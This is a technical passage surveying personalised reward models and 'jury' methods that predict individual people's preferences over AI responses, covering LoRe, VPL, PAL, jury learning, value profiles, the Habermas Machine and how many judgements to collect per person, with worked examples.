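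LoRe also requires every juror's weights to be non-negative and to add up to 1. The weights can then be read as shares, and they can't grow without limit even if the data are separable. But a juror who dislikes a feature can't have a negative weight on it. In the example above, the best allowed weights are (1, 0), so the model treats a juror who dislikes warnings as indifferent to them. Joint training can avoid this by learning a separate feature for the absence of warnings.

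Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, allowed negative weights and tested the difference on 60 simulated users. Each user liked some of ten concepts and disliked others, and all of them judged pairs drawn from the same 1,200 responses. With a single feature, LoRe predicted 50.9 percent of held-out choices, no better than chance, while the signed version predicted 89.0 percent. LoRe's single weight has to equal 1, so every user gets the same reward, whereas a signed weight lets two users rank the responses in opposite orders. With two features LoRe reached 88.8 percent, because non-negative weights on a feature and its opposite can have the same effect as one signed weight.

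The gap at one feature therefore overstates how much LoRe's rule limits predictions in practice. With two features and signed weights, each juror is a point in a plane. A large enough triangle contains all of these points, and every point in a triangle is a weighted average of its corners, so three features with non-negative weights can represent the same jurors exactly. The rule requires only one extra feature, however many there are. The simulated users were also well suited to a single signed feature, which could not have predicted 89 percent of their choices unless most of their disagreement lay along one line. Signed weights are still simpler for a small set of features, especially if the organisers choose the features by hand and cannot rely on training to produce opposing ones.

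### The population direction and the personal term

Freedman's ridge penalty pulls a juror's weights towards zero. If a juror answers no questions, the weights stay at zero and every response ties. Eldagla and colleagues pull the weights towards those of the population instead. They write each juror's weights as

$$w_u = \bar w + \delta_u$$

where $\bar w$ is the same for everyone and δ_u belongs to juror *u*. The first part gives the *population direction*, and the second is the *personal term*. Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition, fits both parts and the features together, with a separate ridge penalty on each part:

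$$\lambda_{\text{pop}} \lVert V \bar w \rVert^2 + \lambda_\delta \, \frac{1}{N} \sum_{u=1}^{N} \lVert V \delta_u \rVert^2$$

*N* is the number of jurors, and *V* is the table of numbers that computes the features from the embedding.

The comparisons alone can't determine this split, because adding a vector to $\bar w$ and subtracting it from every δ_u leaves every juror's weights unchanged. The split depends on the penalties, and at the best fit the average personal term equals λ_pop/λ_δ times $\bar w$. In one set of tests, Eldagla and colleagues used λ_pop = 0.01 and λ_δ = 10, which makes the average personal term a thousandth of the population weights, so in effect whatever the jurors have in common goes into the population weights.

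This is a sensible way to handle jurors who answer few questions, but it makes dissenters look more like the majority. Suppose the population weights are (1, 1) because most people like both detail and warnings. With those weights fixed and a ridge penalty of 0.5 on the personal term, the three choices made by the juror from the earlier example move that juror's weights to (1.42, 0.22). The juror twice chose the response with fewer warnings, yet the model still gives warnings a positive weight, and it gives the juror's own third choice a probability of only 45 percent. If the juror answers the same three questions the same way four times, the weights become (1.85, −0.66), and the weight on warnings is finally negative. A jury that relied on short questionnaires would therefore look more unanimous than it was.

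The split lets researchers measure what personalisation adds. They set every personal term to zero, which leaves one reward model for everybody, and check how much accuracy falls. A related test on the simulated users compared separately fitted directions. In one run, a single direction for the whole population predicted 52.2 percent of held-out choices, and each user's own direction predicted 91.1 percent, so the data contained personal preferences that a model could learn. But when Eldagla and colleagues matched each fitted direction to the most similar planted one, about half of the matches were to the wrong user, so a model can evidently predict a person's choices accurately without recovering exactly what that person values.

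### Why a feature has no fixed meaning

It is tempting to read a juror's weights as a description of the juror. With learned features, this can mislead. Suppose one training run learns detail and warnings as its two features, and another learns their sum and their difference. A juror with weights (1, −1) in the first run has weights (0, 1) in the second, because

$$1 \times \text{detail} - 1 \times \text{warnings} = 0 \times (\text{detail} + \text{warnings}) + 1 \times (\text{detail} - \text{warnings})$$

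The two runs agree on the score of every response, so no comparison could show which version is correct. But the first juror appears to care about two things and the second about one.

To prove this in general, let *R* be any invertible *K* × *K* matrix. Replacing the features *V* by *VR* and the weights *w* by *R*⁻¹*w* leaves the product unchanged, since *VRR*⁻¹*w* = *Vw*. Eldagla and colleagues point out that a suitable *R* can make a single feature look as similar as one likes to any named concept without changing any prediction. They therefore interpret only quantities that stay the same under every *R*, such as the population direction and each juror's complete direction. LoRe's non-negative weights restrict the choice of *R* but still leave many possibilities, because many different triangles contain the same jurors.

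Researchers can still agree on a convention for choosing the features. Shenfeld and colleagues converted their features into principal components, ranked by how much variation each explains, and asked GPT-4 to label each component based on the responses that scored highest and lowest on it. Labels such as "Informal vs. Formal" resembled the traits they had given their simulated users. Such labels are useful for checking a model, but they don't show whether any juror thinks in those terms.

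The choice of *R* can also affect predictions for new jurors. If a feature's values are ten times smaller, the same preference requires a weight ten times larger, and Freedman's ridge penalty on that weight grows a hundredfold, so the fit tends to understate how much a juror cares about that feature. Eldagla and colleagues avoid this by penalising the size of *V*δ_u, which does not depend on the features' units.

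### Encoders and ideal points

*Variational preference learning*, or VPL, drops the weighted sum. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train one network, the encoder, to read a person's comparisons and summarise them as a probability distribution over a list of numbers, *z*. A second network takes the prompt, the response and a *z* drawn from this distribution, and returns a score. Training maximises

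$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid D_u)}\left[\log p(\text{choices} \mid z)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid D_u) \,\Vert\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\right)$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the person's choices. In the second, *D*_u is the person's comparisons, *q* is the encoder's distribution, and KL measures how far *q* departs from the standard bell curve used for everyone.

Because the second network can use *z* in any way, VPL can represent a juror who wants detail in medical answers and brevity elsewhere without needing a separate feature for each case. Adding a new juror takes one pass through the encoder and no fitting. But VPL is much larger than LoRe. By Bose and colleagues' count, it has about 2.4 million trainable numbers on top of a frozen network, while LoRe with eight features has about 33,000, plus eight per person.

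VPL can also fail without any obvious sign. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim and Kim (2026) found that the second network sometimes learned to ignore *z*, a problem known as *posterior collapse*. They suggest two causes. Comparisons of long texts are noisy and hard to compress, so *z* is unreliable early in training. The second network can also predict many choices from the prompt and response alone. Giving everyone the same *z* then reduces accuracy only slightly and brings the KL term to zero, which results in a pooled reward model. In a jury, 30 collapsed juror models would cast identical ballots, and the organisers might mistake this for consensus.

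Kim and Kim also tested for collapse by reversing every choice a user had made, which creates an imaginary user with opposite tastes. The average *z* changed sign in a model that hadn't collapsed and stayed the same in one that had. Their remedy trains the encoder to produce the sign change. They also split the encoder's other output into a part that reverses with the choices and a part that doesn't, and let the influence of *z* vary with the strength of the signal. The weights in the ridge-penalised weighted sum change sign without special training, because reversing all the choices reverses all the feature differences. Its closest equivalent to collapse is a ridge penalty so strong that the personal terms vanish.

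*PAL* (2024) represents each person as an *ideal point* in a space that also contains the responses, and the person prefers whichever response is closer. Ideal points have a long history in political science and psychometrics (*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, 2026). They can represent a juror who prefers a medium-length answer to a short or a long one, which a weight on length alone cannot. To save data, PAL makes each person's point a weighted average of a few shared prototypes.

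The difference from a weighted sum is smaller than it looks. If *f* is the response's position and *a* the juror's, then

$$-\lVert f - a \rVert^2 = 2a \cdot f - \lVert f \rVert^2 - \lVert a \rVert^2$$

The last term is the same for every response, so it cannot change a ranking. The rest is a weighted sum of the entries of *f* and one more feature, −‖*f*‖², which has the same weight for every juror. A network that learns its own features could learn this one too. Bose and colleagues show that PAL's second version, in which the ideal point depends on the prompt, is a special case of their formula.

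Shenfeld and colleagues compared the three approaches on simulated users. An AI judge playing each user chose between a personalised response and the original model's response. The personalised response won this often:

| Answers from each user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

VPL did as well as PReF with five answers but gained nothing between ten and twenty. Bose and colleagues saw something similar on other data, where the encoder's summary of a person hardly changed as more answers came in. A weighted sum can keep learning from new answers because its weights are fitted to each juror. The comparison somewhat favours PReF, because Shenfeld and colleagues built each user from two traits, which a weighted sum can represent easily.

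### Uncertainty about a juror's weights

Adaptation returns one set of weights, however few questions the juror has answered. In the earlier example with a λ of 0.5, the weights were (0.59, −0.59), and the juror had never had to weigh detail against warnings. If one response has 1 more unit of both than another, the two effects cancel, and the model gives each response a 50 percent chance of being chosen. It would make the same prediction for a juror who had weighed detail against warnings many times and was indifferent.

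A probability distribution over the weights distinguishes the two cases. Using the ridge penalty with λ = 0.5 is equivalent to assuming, before any answers, that each weight comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After the three choices, a standard approximation gives the lead of the response with more of both features a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 1.3, so the juror's true probability of choosing that response could be anywhere from roughly 8 to 92 percent.

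Shenfeld and colleagues use this kind of calculation to choose questions. They look for the combination of features that the answers so far are least informative about, and generate two responses that differ in that combination. In the example, the next question would be the one the juror has never faced. Poddar and colleagues also choose questions by uncertainty, which they measure by the spread of the encoder's distribution.

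Two methods from 2026 include the uncertainty in the juror model. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) object that a single set of weights treats every user as equally well understood. Their method combines VPL's encoder with shared features in four steps.

1. The encoder turns each comparison into a bell curve over possible tastes.
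2. The method multiplies the curves together, so that more confident ones count for more.
3. It measures how far the result lies from a few shared reference curves, one for each feature, using the *Wasserstein distance*, which takes both location and width into account.
4. It converts the distances into non-negative weights, with closer references getting more.

The training objective also lowers the model's confidence when the features disagree. Suppose a juror has weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and the chosen response leads by 3 on one feature and trails by 1 on the other. The average lead is 1, which would normally give a probability of 73 percent. The method divides this average by √(1 + πσ²/8), where σ² is the weighted variance of the leads, here 4, and the probability falls to 65 percent. If the response led by 1 on both features, the probability would stay at 73 percent.

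The adjustment is a limited measure of uncertainty because it reflects mixed tastes as well as missing information. A juror whose equal weights were known exactly would get the same reduction. The second step has a related weakness, because two answers that contradict each other narrow the combined curve as much as two that agree. The width of that curve depends only on the widths of the individual curves, and the encoder processes each comparison separately.

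Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, calculate the uncertainty in a person's weights from that person's choices. They start from a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over sets of non-negative weights that add up to 1. They multiply it by the Bradley–Terry probability of the choices and draw samples from the result. The method also estimates how consistently the person chooses. It uses 16 to 29 ready-made reward scores as features and needs no data from other people. Shen and colleagues use the average weights to blend specialised language models, but the same calculation could supply a juror's weights.

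The number of comparisons a juror has answered is a poor guide to how precisely a model estimates that juror's weights. If the two responses in every pair differ only in how detailed they are, the comparisons carry no direct information about the juror's weight on warnings, whether there are ten of them or a thousand. In simulations, the method's 90 percent intervals contained the true value 88.9 percent of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2 percent after 25. This is good evidence that the calculation is right, but not that the intervals would be as reliable for real jurors, because the simulated people chose exactly as the method assumes and their weights were drawn from its prior.

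## Predicting jurors from their descriptions, their words and past labels

The methods described so far learn about a juror only from which responses the juror picked. Organisers can also ask for a juror's age and politics, have the juror write down an opinion, or let a chatbot question the juror about their reasons. This extra information should help most when a juror has answered few questions. But the model may end up predicting the view of a typical person who fits the juror's description, and the vote would then leave out the juror's own view.

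### Jury learning

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) combined people's past labels with their demographic attributes to decide whether online comments are toxic. In its dataset, 17,280 people rated 107,620 social media comments from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic), with five people rating each comment. If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, two people who rated the same comment disagreed 35.9 percent of the time.

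An ordinary classifier gives each comment one predicted rating. Jury learning predicts a separate rating for every person, using three kinds of input:

- The *content embedding* is a language model's embedding of the comment.
- The *annotator embedding* is a list of 32 numbers belonging to one person. The numbers start at random, and training adjusts them until they help to predict that person's ratings.
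- The *group embeddings* are similar lists for the attributes a person reported, such as gender, race, age, education, politics and the importance of religion in their life. Everyone with the same attribute shares its numbers.

The network joins these lists end to end and passes them through layers that multiply entries from different lists together. This lets it raise a religious person's predicted rating of a comment that mocks their faith without changing its predictions for their other ratings. If it could only add up effects, being religious would have to raise a person's predicted ratings of all comments by the same amount. Gordon and colleagues trained all the parts together for two passes through the data. They then froze the language model, because such models quickly overfit, and trained the rest for eight more passes.

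Whoever runs the classifier chooses the jury, which has twelve seats by default. A seat can go to a particular person in the dataset or to a type of person, such as a Black woman or a conservative. For each new comment, the program randomly draws people who fit the seats, predicts each person's rating and averages the ratings. It does this for 100 juries and returns the median of the averages. The median reduces the effect of large errors about a few people, but it doesn't help when the model is wrong about most people in the same way.

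The program can also look for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse its verdict. Suppose nine seats belong to a group with a predicted rating of 0.8 and three to a group with a predicted rating of 1.5. The average is 0.975, just under the threshold for toxicity. Moving one seat to the second group raises the average to 1.03, which changes the verdict to toxic.

To test the model, Gordon and colleagues predicted individual ratings of 5,000 comments that were absent from the training data.

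| Information about the person | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary classifier) | 0.90 |
| Group attributes | 0.81 |
| Group attributes and identity | 0.61 |

The ordinary classifier was also much less accurate for some groups than for others. Its average error was 0.83 for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators, compared with 0.62 and 0.65 for jury learning.

Averaging over a jury removes some of the remaining error. For 550 comments with ten ratings each, jury learning predicted the average rating with an error of 0.27, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier. If the model's errors for different people were independent, averaging ten of them should have reduced the error by a factor of about √10, from 0.61 to 0.19. The errors are therefore probably correlated, and a larger jury would not average away the part they share.

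These results may not carry over to jurors who compare two responses. Some people rate everything as more toxic than others do, and Gordon and colleagues cite earlier work in which just adding or subtracting a fixed amount for each annotator made predictions far more accurate. This adjustment cancels out in comparisons because it shifts both ratings equally. Similarly, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that fitting separate feature weights for each person made predictions of people's ratings of AI responses more accurate but did not detectably change the order in which the model ranked the responses.

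Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators of Discord and Reddit communities to design juries for an imaginary platform. Eighteen took part, and the analysis used the juries of sixteen. The proportion of non-White jurors was 2.9 times that among the dataset's annotators, and the proportion of non-binary jurors was 31.5 times as high. On average, a moderator's jury reversed 13.6 percent of the ordinary classifier's decisions. Two annotators disagreed 46.4 percent of the time about the comments whose classifications were reversed, compared with 37.2 percent for the others.

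The 14 percent figure is often cited as the reason to care who sits on the jury, but it combines the effects of two changes. The moderators' juries differed from the original annotators, and jury learning uses a different network from the ordinary classifier. A cleaner test would run jury learning twice, once with the moderators' juries and once with juries that match the original annotators.

### What group attributes add

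In the toxicity test, adding group attributes reduced the error by 0.09 points, and then adding identity reduced it by another 0.20. The first figure probably overstates how much attributes help once a model knows who the person is. A person's past ratings already reflect much of what their age or politics would predict, and this overlap was credited to the attributes because they were added first. A model with identities but no attributes would have settled the matter, but Gordon and colleagues don't report one.

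Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, compared several descriptions of the same people. They gave a language model one of four kinds of information about a rater:

- nothing
- demographic attributes
- examples of the rater's past answers
- a *value profile*, a short description of the rater's values that another language model had written after reading those examples

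They fine-tuned the predicting model separately for each kind, then tested it on raters who were not in its training data. They measured the information in a description by how much it raises the log probability that the model gives to a rater's actual answer. For example, raising the probability from 50 to 60 percent is worth log₂(0.6/0.5), or 0.26 bits, and raising it from 50 to 57 percent is worth 0.19 bits. If examples did the first and a value profile did the second, the profile would have kept 72 percent of the information in the examples.

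On four large datasets, covering political opinions, hate speech, toxicity and moral judgements, past answers were the most informative. The best value profiles kept more than 70 percent of the information in those answers. Demographic attributes generally added little, and the improvement was not statistically significant, except on the political survey, where a person's political affiliation was a good guide to their opinions. Profiles and attributes together usually predicted better than either alone, so attributes can add information that a profile misses.

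PRISM was the dataset closest to a juror's task, but it had only about 8,000 choices between chatbot responses, too few for firm conclusions. Most of the evidence on demographics therefore comes from judgements of posts and policies, and demographics could matter more or less when people judge chatbot answers.

A model that is given only a person's group predicts least accurately for people who differ from that group. Suppose 70 percent of a group's members are strict about insults and 30 percent are lenient. Strict members call a borderline insult acceptable 20 percent of the time, and lenient members 80 percent of the time. The best prediction from the group alone is "unacceptable" for every member, which is wrong 80 percent of the time for the lenient ones. If all 30 jurors came from this group, all 30 models would predict "unacceptable", although about nine of the jurors would be lenient.

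A few labels can correct this. An answer of "acceptable" is four times as likely from a lenient member as from a strict one, so one such answer raises the odds that the member is lenient from 3:7 to 12:7, a probability of 63 percent. A second raises the probability to 87 percent.

Dissenters are harder to predict even when a model has data about them as individuals. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that evaluators who diverge more from the consensus are harder to simulate. Careless people also diverge from the consensus, so some of this difficulty may be noise. Repeating a few questions would help distinguish a careless juror from a consistent one with unusual views. Demographic quotas for choosing jurors serve a different purpose from prediction, so weak predictions from demographics are no argument against them.

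### Jurors with few labels

An annotator embedding also has to be learned from data. In the toxicity dataset, most people had rated only 20 comments, but the model had to fit 32 numbers for each of them. Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing perspectives of crowdsourced annotators in subjective learning tasks*, point out the same weakness in models that make separate predictions for each annotator. Their method learns a representation of each annotator, and they report that it captures individual perspectives better. They also measure whether it works as well for marginalised annotators as for everyone else, since an average over all annotators could hide a difference.

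Group attributes can help predict a juror who has given few labels or none, because every member's ratings help to fit the group's numbers. Jury learning would have to rely on these attributes for a newcomer, since a person who has rated nothing has no trained embedding. The error of 0.81 for the model with attributes alone is therefore a better guide to jury learning's accuracy for newcomers than 0.61.

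Another option is to assign each juror to one of a few types, based on their labels. Sorensen and colleagues started with 100 value profiles and searched for a small set that together best predicted the raters' answers. They then assigned each new rater to the profile that best fit that rater's known answers. Choosing among eight profiles takes much less evidence than fitting 32 numbers.

On the toxicity data and the political survey, eight shared profiles predicted about as well as a separate profile for each rater. Two profiles kept 60 and 51 percent, respectively, of the information that past answers provide. Shared profiles worked less well for hate speech and moral judgements, where raters seemed to disagree along more dimensions. They outperformed the best demographic grouping of similar size but, like demographic groups, they fit unusual people poorly, because a juror who matches none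 of the eight profiles is still assigned one.

A third way to need fewer labels from each juror is to fit only a small number of personal weights on shared features. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) tested this on judgements of how similar faces look. After 20 judgements from a person, the model predicted that person's other judgements with 65.0 percent accuracy, averaged over 504 people, compared with 58.8 percent for a model of the whole population. This is encouraging for short questionnaires, though faces may vary along fewer dimensions than chatbot responses do.

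### Predicting votes from a written opinion

A juror model can also work without any labels from the juror. Google DeepMind's *Habermas Machine* helps small groups agree on a statement about a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it with thousands of people in the UK, usually in groups of five.

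Each participant has five minutes to write an opinion, and the average opinion is 65 words long. One language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 group statements. A second model, the *personalised reward model*, reads the question, one participant's opinion and one draft, and predicts how much that participant would agree with the draft. With five participants, this gives 80 scores, which are used to rank the drafts for each participant. The system then combines the five rankings to pick a winner, using a voting rule that prevents near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Participants can criticise the winning draft in writing, and the system repeats the process with their criticisms as additional input.

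All participants share one reward model, with no embedding or weights specific to any of them. Its predictions differ between participants only because their written opinions differ, so a new participant can join by writing a paragraph that states their opinion.

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes the training of an earlier version. Participants rated six statements on a seven-point scale, which gives up to 15 pairs per person for each question. The model learned to predict which statement in a pair the person had rated higher. Participants rated every statement twice, and Bakker and colleagues excluded about a third of the people in the training data because their two sets of ratings agreed too little. They also dropped pairs whose ratings differed by only one point.

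Neither paper's main text states how often the reward model predicts a participant's preferences correctly, which is a surprising omission for a system that casts votes on people's behalf. Bakker and colleagues plot its accuracy against six simple baselines, such as choosing the longest statement or the one that shares the most words with the person's opinion. The model beat all six, and a second round of data collection improved it by about one percentage point.

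The indirect evidence is favourable but ambiguous. Bakker and colleagues compared statements selected by predicted agreement against unselected ones from the same generator. On questions that initially divided a group, everyone supported the selected statements 40.8 percent of the time and the unselected ones 31.9 percent. In Tessler and colleagues' experiments, participants preferred the Habermas Machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. But a reward model could produce such results by giving high scores to well-written, moderate statements, even if its scores did not depend on who held which opinion.

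In another test, Bakker and colleagues left some participants' opinions out when generating statements. Those participants agreed with the resulting statements less, by 0.47 points on the seven-point scale, though they rated the quality about the same. This shows that the system as a whole used individual opinions, but the generator also reads them, so it alone could account for the difference.

Another result leaves room for doubt about the reward model. People's ratings of the outcome did not differ reliably between choosing the statement with the highest average predicted agreement and choosing the one with the highest predicted agreement from the least satisfied participant. This could be because good compromises please everyone, as Bakker and colleagues suggest, or because the model's predictions barely differed between participants. Swapping two participants' opinions and measuring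 how far the model's accuracy falls would test the second explanation.

Training on people's actual preferences seems to help. Tessler and colleagues found evidence that their 1.4-billion-parameter reward model outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model that they prompted but did not train for the task. Today's language models are far stronger than Gemini 1.5 Pro, so prompting alone may now do better.

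Predicting from text can also favour people who write well. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the system, warns that the model's predictions may be wrong for people who struggle to express their views or who most naturally write in non-standard English or another language. It compares this problem to a confusing ballot paper. Its suggested remedies include showing people their predicted rankings so that they can correct them, and asking someone a follow-up question when the prediction for them is uncertain.

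People using the Habermas Machine write a new opinion on each question, but a chatbot's jurors could not write a paragraph about every prompt it receives. They would have to describe their views in general terms and trust the model to apply them to cases they had not considered.

### Questioning the juror

A conversation can draw out a more detailed description. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) built a *verbal reward model*, a language model that judges behaviour after reading a record of its four-step conversation with one person.

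1. The system shows the person a varied set of examples. The person says whether each one is acceptable and why.
2. The language model suggests which features the person seems to be relying on, and proposes others they might consider. The person responds and can change their mind.
3. The system finds a new example about which the language model is most uncertain, and asks the person to judge and explain it.
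4. The whole conversation becomes part of the prompt, and the language model judges new cases on the person's behalf.

Uncertainty here is 1 minus the gap between the probabilities of the two possible verdicts. An example with probabilities of 55 and 45 percent scores 0.9, and one with 95 and 5 percent scores 0.1, so the system would query the first. The language model's parameters do not change at any step.

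Blair and colleagues tested the method with GPT-3.5 on two tasks. In the first, 21 participants decided whether a character in an apple-picking game was behaving respectfully towards the others. In the second, nine participants judged Moral Machine dilemmas. After the conversation, each person labelled 50 scenarios. One comparison system used explained examples but skipped the reflective dialogue. Others were small neural networks trained on either one participant's labels or everyone's, with 30 labels per person.

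| Method | Respect | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal model with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Verbal model without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Separate network for each person | 59% | 79% |
| One network for everyone | 48% | 77% |

The figures for respect are *balanced accuracy*, which weights both verdicts equally, so always choosing the more common one scores 50 percent. For the moral dilemmas, the table shows the better of two kinds of separate network, which used a list of numbers describing each scenario. A version given images instead reached 67 percent.

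Reflection helped on both tasks, though the second result came from only nine people and was borderline significant (p = 0.05). Participants labelled the test scenarios after the conversation, during which several had revised their idea of respect. Some of the advantage may therefore arise because only the reflective model was given a record of that change. Organisers would also want to know whether a juror who changed their mind in this way had discovered their own view or adopted the chatbot's suggestion.

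The results for the single network suggest that individual models are more useful when people's judgments differ more. Participants used 12 different features to judge respect, and only one pair relied on exactly the same set. A network trained on everyone's labels did no better than chance, despite having 21 times as much data as each separate network. In the moral dilemmas, participants agreed more, and pooling their labels reduced performance only slightly or even improved it.

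For the dilemmas, the conversation took each person about 18 minutes, whereas 30 labels would have taken about 7 minutes at the participants' pace. The separate networks trained on those labels were also 14 percentage points more accurate than GPT-3.5 was with the conversation. GPT-3.5 is a very old model, and a newer one would probably predict better from the same conversation. Even so, organisers with an hour of each juror's time should compare the two methods before replacing labels with conversation.

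Asking jurors to rate their own priorities would be quicker than either, but it may not work. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, adding people's self-reported priorities to a pooled model lowered its accuracy on unseen rankings by 0.07 percentage points. Replacing a simple pooled model with a more flexible one that also used no information about individuals raised accuracy by 1.11 points.

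*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) shows how much a good description could help in principle. A model given the exact criteria that mattered to a person picked the right response about 98 to 99 percent of the time, partly because those criteria also define which response counts as right. Leading reward models reached 70 to 75 percent with no information about the person, because many personal criteria overlap with what almost everyone wants, such as a clear structure. A juror model could therefore be right about 70 percent of the time without having learned anything about its juror.

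## How many people to ask and how many judgements to collect from each

Organisers who can pay for 10,000 judgements could ask 100 people for 100 each, or 10,000 people for one each. The first plan provides more information about each person, and the second provides more about the population. A jury needs both, because the shared reward features have to suit many people and the weights have to be fitted to each juror.

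### Why more people usually beat more judgements

Barreto and colleagues derived a bound that shows how the two numbers affect error. Take a reward model that someone fixed before seeing the data, and let *m* people, drawn at random from the population, make *n* judgements each. The model's average penalty on these judgements is an estimate of its average penalty over the whole population. The penalty is the usual logarithmic one, capped and rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is off by no more than

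$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{W}{n} + B\right)}\,\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

The *within-person variance*, *W*, measures how much the penalty varies across one person's judgements, averaged over people. The *between-person variance*, *B*, measures how much the average penalty differs from person to person, and is large if the model fits some people well and others badly.

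More judgements per person shrink only the *W* term, because *n* doesn't divide *B*. More people shrink the effect of both. Suppose δ is 0.05, *W* is 0.04 and *B* is 0.01. The same 10,000 judgements then give very different bounds:

| People | Judgements each | *W*/*n* + *B* | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0.0104 | 0.043 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.006 |

With 100 people, even an unlimited number of judgements each would lower the bound only from 0.043 to 0.042. By then the organisers know almost exactly how well the model fits those 100 people, and the remaining uncertainty is about everyone else. The 10,000 judgements from 100 people give about the same variance as 480 judgements from 480 different people.

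The bound is smallest with one judgement per person, though Barreto and colleagues accept that this may not be feasible. If recruiting and instructing a person costs as much as *c* judgements, the best number of judgements per person is √(*cW*/*B*), a standard result in survey sampling. With the variances above and a *c* of 25 (half an hour at 50 comparisons an hour), that is 10 judgements each.

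### Why one judgement per juror is too few

A small bound limits the gap between the measured penalty and the true one, but both could still be high, so the model may not be accurate. The bound also applies only to a model fixed in advance, whereas training picks a model because it fits the data. For trained models, Barreto and colleagues prove a second bound, in which *g* also grows with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models training could have returned. Allowing a different reward for each person increases that number. It also lowers the best penalty any model could achieve if people disagree, but if they all agree, it only increases the amount of data needed.

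One judgement can't determine a juror's own weights. With eight features and the ridge penalty described earlier, the fitted weights after one comparison are a multiple of the feature difference between the two responses. If the chosen response was more detailed and the responses were otherwise alike, detail gets a positive weight and the other seven features get zero, whatever the juror's other preferences are.

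Single judgements are also of little use for learning the features, at least when each person's weights are unrestricted. Whatever the features are, the training program can nearly always find weights that reproduce one answer, so the answer can't show which features are better. With eight features, the same is true of up to eight answers per person, unless some of the comparisons duplicate each other. Even if coin tosses decided 16 answers, some set of eight weights would reproduce all of them half the time. Penalties on the weights reduce this problem, but the people who supply data for the features still need to answer more than a handful of questions each.

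The usual solution is to first learn the features from many people's comparisons, then collect more comparisons per person from the jurors to estimate their weights. For a jury of 30, researchers might ask 1,000 outsiders for 20 comparisons each and the jurors for 50 each. The outsiders don't vote, but their 20,000 comparisons determine which differences between jurors the models can represent.

The bound can cover both stages if fitting a person's weights counts as part of the model. Each person in the broad data then supplies a few judgements for fitting and at least one more for measuring the penalty, so "one judgement per person" means one in addition to those used for fitting.

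### An experiment with 13 planted preferences

Barreto and colleagues tested the two-stage approach on simulated people, whose preferences they could control. They defined 13 measurable properties of a response. Some were superficial, such as its length, its average word length and the share of its letters that are vowels. Others were grammatical, such as the proportion of adverbs, or depended on meaning, such as the proportion of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated person either liked or disliked each property and always chose the response with the higher total. This allows 2¹³ = 8,192 different people.

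In the standard set-up, 60 such raters labelled about 61,000 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. The reward model, built on a language model with 2 billion parameters, learned its own features, usually 32, without access to the 13 properties. The researchers then froze the features, fitted weights for 500 new raters and tested the predictions on new pairs.

| Answers from each new person | Accuracy |
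|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

With five answers or fewer, the personal models were less accurate than a pooled reward model, which needs no answers from the new person and was right 62.6 percent of the time. Organisers who have only a few answers from a juror should start from the population's weights, as Eldagla and colleagues' method does. Most of the improvement came by 30 answers, although the accuracy at that point has a 99 percent confidence interval of about 8 points on either side.

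Accuracy also rose when the number of raters increased from 20 to 100, as the theory predicts. But the researchers lengthened training so that each rater still supplied about the same number of examples. The 100 raters supplied about five times as much data as the 20, so the experiment did not test whether more raters would be better for a fixed budget. When the simulated people disagreed more, the pooled model became much less accurate, while the personal models barely changed as long as they had at least 32 features, more than twice the number of properties that mattered.

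The alternatives did worse with ten answers per person. A small neural network trained together with the weights, on top of a frozen language model, reached 55 percent, and a deeper version reached 52 percent. With 100 answers, they reached only 57 and 56 percent.

Barreto and colleagues also gave ten of a person's choices to two large language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and asked them to predict the next one, but both performed at chance level. The researchers suggest that the models ignored the examples and judged the answers by their usual standards, which have little to do with vowels or adverbs. In a follow-up test, the simulated person's choices depended only on helpfulness, as scored by GPT-4. Gemini was right 63.4 percent of the time without examples and 62.0 percent with ten, which supports this explanation. Both models are now old, and a current one might well work out the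 pattern. Choices based on properties like alliteration are also unusually hard to predict for a model that assumes people choose for ordinary reasons.

The researchers also tested how well the models pick good responses from a list, as a jury needs them to do. For each prompt, the pooled model chose from up to 40 candidates, as did a personal model fitted to 30 answers. The simulated person preferred the personal model's choice more often, and that model's advantage grew with the number of candidates. In another test, publicly available reward models stood in for people, and each was held out in turn as the new person. Personal models fitted to 50 answers matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. This test used only pairs on which at least three of the eight or ten reward models disagreed with the majority, so it shows what personalisation can do where there is real disagreement but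 doesn't show how much disagreement is typical.

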